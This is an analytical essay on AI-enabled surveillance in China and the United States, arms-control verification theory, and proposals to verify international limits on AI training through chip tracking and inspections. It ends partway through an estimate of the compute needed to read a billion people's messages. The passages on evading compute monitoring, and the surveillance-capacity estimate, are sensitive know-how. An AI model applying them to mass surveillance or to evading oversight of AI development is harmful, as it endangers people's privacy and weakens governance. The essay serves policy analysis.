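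*The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, draws on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and tests of language models. It concludes that China uses language models to automate censorship and to suppress dissent before it spreads, and that the Communist Party has created market incentives for private firms to build censorship tools. The Human Rights Foundation notes in a summary that the models censor politically sensitive images as well as text. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) cites research by Alex Colville of the China Media Project suggesting that the controls inside Chinese models were tightening.

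Nathan Attrill, a researcher at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), told ABC 17 News that AI lets the Chinese Communist Party "monitor more people, more closely, with less effort". ASPI receives money from the Australian and other foreign governments, some of them China's rivals, but its main sources are Chinese documents and AI models that others can examine. These sources are clearer evidence of what the tools are for than of how many people the tools have harmed.

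### Foreign intelligence and Americans' messages

The main American programme for collecting foreigners' messages grew out of the response to the attacks of September 2001. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit rules once a year for choosing targets and handling the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews the rules but not the individual targets. The government can then order American phone and internet companies to hand over messages. Grayer (2026), in *FISA*, adds that the government can compel access to traffic crossing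 the internet's "backbone".

ODNI, which oversees the agencies, reports in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that they had 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20 percent more than the year before. If a target writes to someone in Chicago, that person's side of the conversation also goes into the database, and the FBI can search it for that person's name. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, reports that the FBI made 119,383 such searches about Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. ODNI attributes much of the drop to tighter controls and more cautious staff.

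According to the same fact sheet, Section 702 contributed to 53 percent of the FBI's technical reporting on China. Some of this collection is plainly part of the rivalry with Beijing, but the programme contributed to a higher share of the reporting on Russia and Iran, at 77 percent for each. In 2025 the court also approved its use against foreign drug trafficking.

### Drone video, data brokers and immigration raids

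American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording more video than analysts could watch. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, trained software to pick out 38 kinds of object in the video, such as vehicles and people. Google worked on the project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after about 4,000 of its employees signed a protest. Other companies took over, and Maven grew into a system that combines satellite images, radar and other data to suggest targets.

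China's armed forces also buy AI for intelligence and reconnaissance. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study of 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment, found these among the most common purposes.

American agencies also buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. Phone apps and advertising companies sell records of where people go and what they read, and data brokers resell them. In 2022, an expert panel told the director of national intelligence that the data on sale covered nearly everyone and could be as sensitive as the results of a wiretap. Phone location files contain no names, but the house where a phone is every night and the office where it is every weekday usually identify its owner, and software can make that inference for millions of phones.

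US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) combines several of these methods. In 2025 it gave its officers Mobile Fortify, an app that lets them photograph someone in the street and compare the face with about 200 million government images. It also signed a $30 million contract with the software company Palantir for a system to help choose whom to deport and track their cases. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit in January 2026 that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. That month the news site 404 Media reported that Mobile Fortify had given two different names for the same detained woman.

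Like the Xinjiang platform, ICE's tools combine a street check with a central file. The two systems differ a good deal in whom they cover and what the state may do afterwards. Xinjiang officials sent people to camps without charge for lawful acts such as using WhatsApp. ICE has to name a breach of immigration law, and detainees can go to court, though someone the app misidentifies may spend days in custody first.

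### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 showed how much the American rules leave to contracts. The Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War) wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

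Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but objected that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. On this view, a promise to obey the law offers little protection, because the law was written when nobody could do this to everybody at once. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and that restrictions in a model might make it fail during one.

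On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found the record justifying these actions "slim". Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, with the majority finding it reasonable and seeing no retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November,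 according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon. The contract wording in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and counts "deliberate" tracking with purchased data as surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* warns that "intentionally" and "deliberate" could remove most of the promise's protection, since an agency that searches a huge dataset for foreigners will also collect Americans' data unintentionally.

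So the Pentagon accepted a limit in one contract that was close to one it had rejected in another. The dispute seems to have been at least as much about who interprets the limits as about any plan for mass surveillance, and no such plan has become public. Two civil-liberties groups filed a brief on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect and what AI could do with it (ACLU and CDT, 2026). A contract can limit only how the company's own product is used, and an agency that dislikes the terms can look for another supplier.

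### What the law prevents

American law protects people unevenly from surveillance. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling does not apply to data that anyone can buy. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict government purchases of such data, but the Senate did not vote on it. No federal law specifically governs police use of facial recognition, though some states and cities restrict it.

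The main dispute has been over searches of Section 702 data. The surveillance court found in 2022 that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches, including some on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Reformers want agents to get a judge's approval before looking for an American's messages. Officials reply that the government already lawfully holds the messages and that a second warrant would slow down work on terrorism and espionage. A former NSA lawyer made this argument to Congress in testimony quoted by KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a personal newsletter, makes a good point for the reformers, which is that an inspector can later check a warrant application for lies because it is a sworn statement, whereas a database search leaves only a log entry.

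Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree on its renewal. Collection continued under court orders from March that remain valid for a year, until 17 March 2027 according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. If Congress does not act before then, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target. The director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Two senior Republican senators have suggested preparing an executive order in case the court orders expire without a renewal.

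Other American checks have weakened. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews Section 702, and left it without enough members to do its work.

China also has privacy laws. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows face-recognition cameras in public places only for public security, and rules in force since June 2025 bar businesses from making face recognition the only way to identify a customer when other methods would work. Before these rules existed, a law lecturer in Hangzhou sued a wildlife park that demanded a face scan at the gate, and in 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his data.

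These laws restrain companies much more than the police. Chinese criminal procedure requires "strict approval" for wiretaps and similar methods, but the police grant that approval themselves, and the Party controls the courts that could hear an appeal. Human Rights Watch argued that much of what the Xinjiang app required broke Chinese law, but the law did not prevent its use. Higher authorities sometimes discipline officials when an abuse causes a scandal. In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 people red, which barred them from travelling, because many of them planned to protest over frozen bank deposits. After a public outcry, the Party punished five officials.

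The American system produces a public record of abuses, often years late, that courts and Congress can act on. China has no routine disclosure of this kind, so outsiders mostly depend on leaks and tender documents. This would be a serious imbalance in a treaty, because an American breach might come out in a lawsuit even without inspections, but a Chinese one probably would not.

### Who buys and who sells

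In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein made the first broad count of countries using AI surveillance. He searched news reports and other public sources on 176 countries for smart-city platforms, face recognition and policing software, and found that at least 75 used one or more of them. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. About half of advanced democracies used such systems, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. A 2022 update raised the count to 97 of 179 countries.

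The index records whether a country has a system, so one trial at an airport counts as much as a national network. It also does not distinguish lawful use from abuse. Its most useful finding for arms control may be that the same government will deal with suppliers from several countries. Saudi Arabia, for example, had dealings with Chinese, American, Japanese and British firms.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest. Local police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. To see whether the purchases reduced protest, the economists compared places on days when the weather favoured it. Places that had bought more of the technology had fewer protests on those days than expected. Companies that won these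 contracts produced about 49 percent more software products over the next two years than before.

An earlier paper by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman suggests why. They compared contracts from police forces that had many cameras with contracts from forces that had few. Contracts from the forces with many cameras led firms to write more commercial software, presumably because the firms could train their systems on the video. The comparison makes it less likely that the increase arose simply because the police picked firms that were already growing.

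*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) counts 201 face-recognition deals abroad by Chinese firms and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years of unrest in the buyer's country. American AI exports did not show this pattern. The count ignores the size of each deal, and the buyers' worsening politics may have led to the purchases as much as resulted from them. But demand from worried governments explains the timing of these sales better than a plan by China to spread its system would.

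### Is it an arms race?

In an arms race, each side builds because the other does, and would build less if the other stopped. Simultaneous growth in Chinese and American surveillance does not prove there is an arms race, because phones and cameras became cheaper everywhere, which could also explain the growth.

The evidence that each country reacted to the other is strongest for armies and intelligence agencies. Project Maven's immediate target was Islamic State, but the memo that created it also said the Pentagon needed AI to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". China's 2017 plan called AI a new focus of international competition. The Snowden leaks gave Beijing a reason to replace American equipment, and Salt Typhoon gave Washington a reason to watch Chinese hackers more closely. Officials in both countries also cite the rival when they want money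 or legal powers, so speeches are weaker evidence than changes in what agencies buy or collect.

Most of the evidence suggests that each country expanded police surveillance for domestic reasons. Chinese police bought cameras after local protests, and the Xinjiang campaign followed attacks and unrest in the region. ICE bought its surveillance tools because Trump promised mass deportations. None of these purchases corresponds to what the other country's police were doing. American companies also sold China much of its early equipment, which would be unusual in an arms race. An Associated Press investigation in 2025 found that these companies had to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state.

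Exports of surveillance technology look like ordinary commercial competition, partly shaped by politics. Chinese firms want customers, Chinese state banks finance some of the sales, and US restrictions on those firms have both strategic and human-rights motives.

The three activities affect one another. If police surveillance contracts help Chinese companies write better software, they also make those companies stronger competitors abroad and perhaps better suppliers to the army. That gives the United States some interest in what Chinese police buy. But neither government has offered to buy less in return for the other's restraint.

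## When inspection costs too much security: theory from 2019 to 2026

Two rivals in an arms race could both save money by agreeing to the outcome they would have reached by arming, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but that does not explain why states so often refuse inspections that could prove their compliance. Coe and Vaynman attribute these refusals to a transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring that proves compliance can also make the inspected state less secure. Their bargaining model shows how much monitoring a deal needs and when that much would be too dangerous to allow.

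### A deal without inspectors

In the model, one state may arm and the other watches it. In each round they bargain over how to divide something both want, such as territory or influence. The watching state can offer a division, or it can end the bargaining with a costly step such as invading or building its own weapons. The arming state can reject the offer, which leads to conflict, or accept it and then decide in secret whether to spend money on new weapons.

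The effort may succeed or fail in any given round. Success becomes known at once, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength to demand a better division. If the effort fails, the watching state may or may not notice the attempt.

Without a deal the arming state arms, and the watching state either puts up with this or responds at a cost. Under a deal the arming state holds back, and the watching state rewards it with better offers until it detects cheating. If the watching state has only its own spies and satellites, such a deal is possible when

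*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)*

- δ (delta) is the weight the states give to the next round compared with this one.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one round of arming succeeds.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the total gain to both states from having a deal.
- k is the cost of one round of arming.
- W − V is the prize for success. W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and V is what it would get if the deal collapsed.

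The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected prize minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward the cheater stands to lose. The cheater loses it if the arming succeeds, because everyone then knows, or if the arming fails and the other side notices.

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1, k is 0.2 and W − V is 6. The temptation is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.2, or 0.37. If S is 2, τ has to be only about 0.11, so the watching state can miss almost nine out of ten failed attempts. If S is 0.5, τ has to be about 0.75. These values are only illustrative, but they show that a deal can survive poor monitoring only if it is valuable enough.

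The required τ also depends on speed, rising from 0.11 to about 0.37 if λ doubles to 0.2 while S stays at 2. A bigger prize also raises the required τ. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs would matter much more if the other side had none.

The United States and China can both arm, a case Coe and Vaynman cover in an appendix. The gain from the deal must then outweigh the two states' combined temptations. If each state faces the temptation in the example, an S of 2 requires each to detect about 32 percent of the other's failed attempts, and an S of 0.5 is too small even if both detect all of them. In practice, S would probably be larger when both states save on weapons.

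Neither state gains much when the other removes police cameras, so S is close to zero for domestic surveillance, and better monitoring cannot make up for such a small gain. The trade-off matters mainly for espionage and for police systems that also help an army or an intelligence service.

### How access can make a deal impossible

Inspectors raise τ. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether the host was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Their proof assumes rounds short enough that a state can arm only a little before the other can respond. This is reasonable for a shipyard, but less so for software that an operator can replace in minutes.

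Inspectors usually learn more than whether the host is complying, and the watching state may then do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. The host knows this and limits access. A deal therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

In the example, all future rounds are worth 20 in total. Suppose that a conflict without inspections would leave the watching state with 18.5 and the arming state with 1, so that S is 0.5. In the model, a deal with inspectors fails if their access raises what the watching state would get from a conflict above about 18.6. The inspectors would therefore have to achieve a detection rate of at least 75 percent while improving their own country's position by no more than about 0.1.

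The trade-off is worse for small items that a state can make quickly, in many places, or under cover of civilian work, because finding them requires more searching. It is also worse when other secrets are in the same buildings, because the search is then more dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided some of this danger by giving inspectors close access to reactors and centrifuge plants, but not easy access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

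### Saddam's palaces

Coe and Vaynman's main example of a failed deal is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It could have let inspectors confirm the suspension, but it obstructed them.

The United States could not settle the question from outside Iraq. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before 1991, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore needed to search the places where Iraq was likely to hide weapons, but Saddam often relied on those same places for his safety. He lived in palaces large enough to conceal a laboratory, and the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes, also ran his personal protection.

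Saddam had good reason to worry, because the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sensitive sites such as the palaces and the Special Security Office. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons. Much of this account comes from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, whose research Coe and Vaynman credit.

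Coe and Vaynman follow Koblentz in rejecting some analysts' view that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Saddam did tell an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried that inspectors would show Iran where Iraq was vulnerable. That would be the same trade-off with a different enemy, though a prisoner's account of his own motives is weak evidence.

The evidence explains well why Iraq kept inspectors out of particular buildings. It is less convincing support for Coe and Vaynman's larger claim that Iraq and the United States would have avoided war without the trade-off. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said sanctions should stay even if Iraq met its weapons obligations, so Saddam had little reason to expect a reward for openness. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with much better access, including to palaces, and the United States invaded four months later.

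In theory, a neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid the trade-off. In Iraq, however, the CIA used United Nations inspectors to gather intelligence.

### Secrecy or domestic politics

Older studies, including Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban talks, blame failures to reach arms-control deals more on domestic politics than on secrecy. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because each state refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks.

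Their account of the INF Treaty suggests that the two explanations are hard to separate. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections at its own plants. By 1987 it had settled for monitoring one Soviet factory with a sensor that did not reveal the design of the permitted missiles. The sensor reduced the real risk of exposure. The Soviet secrets were much the same as before, but political leaders in Moscow now considered them less important, having decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

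Officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons can also cite the danger to secrets, and their memoranda will look like evidence for the theory. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows the cases were important, but not that the trade-off caused all that spending.

### Which technologies states have managed to limit

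The danger from inspection depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) scored 24 military technologies on distinguishability and integration. They scored distinguishability higher when military and civilian versions look different, come from different factories, operate in different places, and take a long time to convert. They scored integration higher when a technology is cheap and has many uses. Some technologies changed over time, so the study has 29 cases.

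| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell from civilian use | Long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970: agreements, some without inspectors | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to tell from civilian use | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953: no agreements except a germ-weapons ban without verification |

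Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand box the "dead zone". In this box, states need close inspection to tell permitted from forbidden activity, but such inspection exposes too much other information.

In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the 1972 missile talks. Vaynman and Volpe add that the missiles had become easier to recognise.

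Satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart by purpose. Early ones did little, and their purposes were fairly obvious. From the 1970s, spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In one of them, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle.

Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of their 29 cases as strong support for their theory and none as evidence against it. This result deserves some suspicion. They give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores (hard to distinguish, few military uses, many civilian ones) but put them in different boxes, which match how the two treaties turned out. They also count motor vehicles as strong support, although they list no attempt to limit them. The two dimensions predict less than the table suggests, but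 they are still useful for asking what an inspector would have to see.

The study also leaves out technologies that only support weapons, such as communications and codebreaking. According to Vaynman and Volpe, most of these would score badly on both dimensions, but states also have little to gain from limiting them. Much surveillance technology belongs in this group, so the study does not directly test whether states could limit it.

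### A satellite, a camera network and an analyst's software

Reconnaissance satellites are the easiest surveillance systems to monitor, because other countries can track them with telescopes and radar and work out what they pass over. It is harder to tell what their pictures are for, since armies, mapmakers and farmers may all buy images from the same company. Countries could verify a limit on the number of large satellites without inspectors, but verifying a limit on what the satellites photograph would require access to ground stations, where inspectors might learn which targets an army was preparing to attack.

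A city camera network is harder to monitor because an inspector can see the cameras but not what the police use them for, and the network also has many civilian uses. An inspector would learn less about the host's army than at a missile base, but could learn where the cameras have blind spots and how the police follow suspected spies. In China the same systems help protect the Communist Party from unrest, so its leaders might see a foreign inspector much as Saddam Hussein saw the weapons inspectors at his palaces.

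An intelligence agency's analysis software is the worst case on both dimensions. A program that transcribes calls and links names works the same way whether the target is a missile brigade or a newspaper. An inspector would have to see the searches and the data behind them to judge how the agency used it. The data would reveal which phone networks the agency had broken into and perhaps which officials it had recruited. A warship can still fight after a foreign officer has measured it, but the software would lose its value, because these sources and methods stop working once the target knows about them.

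### Better sensors also spy better

New technology could check compliance without anyone entering a secret building. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that such technology makes agreements easier when it works from outside a country, because the other state could use it to spy with or without a treaty. Small commercial satellites are her best example. By April 2021 almost 1,000 satellites weighing 10 kilograms or less were operating, and companies and universities owned about 80 percent of them. A government that finds a violation in a commercial picture can also publish the picture without exposing its own spy satellites.

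Equipment that the host must let in is a harder problem. The host needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, which means both sides can limit what the equipment collects and show that it collected nothing more. A fixed camera allows a good deal of control because the two sides can agree on its direction and resolution. A human inspector allows less because nobody can stop the inspector from looking around or show what the inspector remembers.

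AI does badly by this standard. Governments keep their AI systems secret, and even a neural network's developers often can't explain its results. A host that releases a harmless-looking file can't be sure what the other side's software will infer by combining it with other files. A cheat could also use AI to fake satellite pictures or to design markings that make software mistake a tank for a delivery lorry. Analysts might expose a fake after a few days, but by then the cheat may have moved the tank. Vaynman expects AI to make agreements easier when states monitor from outside, but harder overall.

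She wrote before agencies had language models. These probably strengthen her argument about inference, because a monitor can now use them to search maintenance records and staff lists as well as pictures. A treaty on AI-enabled surveillance would have an extra problem, because a monitor that used AI to check compliance would be using the technology the treaty was meant to limit.

Vaynman suggests relying more on public satellite data, having rivals develop monitoring software together, and finding technical ways for a state to prove its own compliance. Public satellite data would do little to help monitor surveillance systems, because satellite images can't show what a server is searching for. Joint development is more relevant, because a tool that Chinese and American engineers built together would be less likely to surprise either side, though each could still analyse the output later with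 its own software.

### Daley's loop

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. He considers a US-China agreement to declare large AI training runs in advance, which chip records might help to verify. A state that fears what the other could infer from its records will release fewer of them. The gaps leave doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand closer inspection. That demand makes the other state more afraid of espionage. Better analysis software may remove some of the doubt, but it also lets the monitor infer more from whatever it receives, including old records it has kept.

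This account of how talks could go wrong is plausible, but Daley offers no case in which the whole loop occurred, and some of the history is evidence against it. Washington reduced its demand for test-ban inspections partly because it had better earthquake data, and the INF negotiators reached a deal after agreeing to inspect less. But both cases involved physical objects and slow-changing instruments, and AI software improves much faster.

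Daley proposes three ways to slow the loop. The first, which he calls filterability, is to design the monitoring system so that it separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the host check what left the building. Filterability extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control, and the sensor at the Soviet missile factory was a simple version of it. It could work for chips if the question is how much computing a training run used, because the answer is a number. Daley says that nobody has shown it would work against a determined state, and that it cannot limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

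A filter might work for parts of a city camera network, for example by reporting how many searches the police made in a month without naming anyone. For an intelligence agency, though, inspectors would usually need to know whom it watched and why, and a filter cannot report that without revealing the secret it is supposed to protect.

He also wants trusted experts to test claims about cheating and publish how uncertain the results are, so that opponents can't treat every imaginable trick as a reason to reject the agreement. If Washington and Moscow had had such a panel in 1963, it could have tested how well an underground cavity muffles an explosion, though each government would still have had to decide how much risk to accept. For surveillance, the experts would also need to know how agencies hide their work, and few governments would reveal that to a panel that included the other side.

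Finally, Daley proposes that the two countries test monitoring tools together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear explosions, and the eventual test-ban treaty used many of their ideas, but the work took two decades. Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI. The scientists could compare earthquake records without giving away much of military value, but American and Chinese engineers would need data like an intelligence agency's own to find out whether a filter protects its sources. They could make up the data, but then neither government would know how well the filter worked on real intelligence.

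## Proposals to verify limits on AI, and what they would miss, 2023 to 2026

A government can report how many AI chips it owns without revealing what it does with them. Since 2023, researchers have designed treaties based on this kind of reporting. Most of these treaties would limit the training of very powerful AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. But surveillance depends mostly on inference, which means running an already trained model.

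### Why count chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, electricity and skilled staff as well as chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been through formal peer review, explains why chips are the easiest of these to account for. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space, but a large AI project needs thousands of specialised chips for months.

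Few companies can make those chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A treaty would also have to cover China's emerging supply chain.

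Big data centres are conspicuous too. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), energy monitoring can detect large clusters and roughly estimate how many operations they perform, and infrared images can pick up the heat from undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Nobody has tested these estimates against a government that was trying to hide its data centres.

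*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, which makes any single site less revealing.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether a chip owner used its chips as it claims, whether that use followed the rules, whether the owner left out any other use of those chips, and whether it has undeclared chips. An owner who wanted to cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were least able to answer. The paper describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four questions for projects that use thousands of chips.

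Security features inside the chips would reveal the most. A chip with "secure boot" runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the code and data that produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector test a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. But researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and one graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module in 2020. The United States and China would also have to trust chips the other had designed or made. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

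Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit some taps to existing machines, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Taps also need either unencrypted data or the decryption key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Inspectors would still have to check that record against the declared work, and the method does not address undeclared clusters.

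Analog sensors measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals. A cluster that draws more power than its declared job needs may also be doing something else. Inspectors would also rerun random pieces of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides guard. Small jobs could go undetected because they fall within the margin of error. The experiments are at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, not from a data centre run by a hostile government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work when the cloud provider cooperates, but that nobody has systematically tested whether it still can when someone deliberately disguises the work.

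The last three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes would let employees report violations in confidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, so many people could leak a secret project of that size. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but they would probably work badly between the United States and China, because an engineer who spoke to the other side's inspectors could be prosecuted for spying. A government could also restrict the secret work to a few loyal people, and may need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering.

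Interviews with staff might reveal inconsistent stories. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. The remaining layer, national intelligence, needs no consent from the other side and is the only one that both governments already have in place.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. They still expect that a determined state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

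### A draft treaty

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if it is built with anything like present methods. Scher and Thiergart surveyed verification methods for MIRI in November 2024, asking how states could locate chips, confirm that known chips were not doing a large training run, and make sure that a safety test examined the right model. Most of the methods needed years of research, but inspectors with enough access could replace many of them. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras with existing technology.

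The draft agreement published by Scher and colleagues in November 2025 relies heavily on access for inspectors. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, under a council initially made up of the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a low limit given that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

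The draft borrows from many of the older treaties. Its list of clusters resembles the Washington Naval Treaty's list of ships. For its rule against concealing or dispersing chips, it cites the ABM Treaty and three other nuclear agreements that protected national technical means. It also has a precedent for Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but could not easily sign alongside China. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

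A new technical body would run the inspections. Either Washington or Beijing could veto its decisions, which would make it weaker than the "IAEA for AI" that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others proposed in 2023. Another proposal, "Chips for Peace", would share the benefits of AI among states that regulate it and withhold chips from the rest. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, notes that clubs of advanced states risk dividing the world into haves and have-nots, a complaint critics also make about the nuclear rules.

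Counting operations also becomes less useful over time. By the draft's figures, the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, 10<sup>24</sup> operations could train a model that would take 27 times as many today. To address this, MIRI proposes restricting AI research too, and checking on researchers through interviews, embedded auditors and monitoring of where they work. Such a treaty would add to the surveillance of scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that it could help authoritarian governments, but think an uncontrolled race would help them more. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

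### Reading a billion people's messages

The treaty designs aim at training runs that use enormous amounts of compute. A rough calculation shows how much less a government needs to read its population's messages. The assumptions are illustrative:

- The government watches one billion people.
- The model reads 1,000 tokens a day for each of them. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about 750 words of English.
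- The model has 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.
- Reading one token takes two operations per parameter. This common approximation ignores some of the work on long texts and any writing of summaries.
- Each chip performs 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 30 percent of an H100's rated speed.
- The work arrives evenly over 24 hours.

*1,000,000,000 people × 1,000 tokens × 10,000,000,000 parameters × 2 = 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a day*

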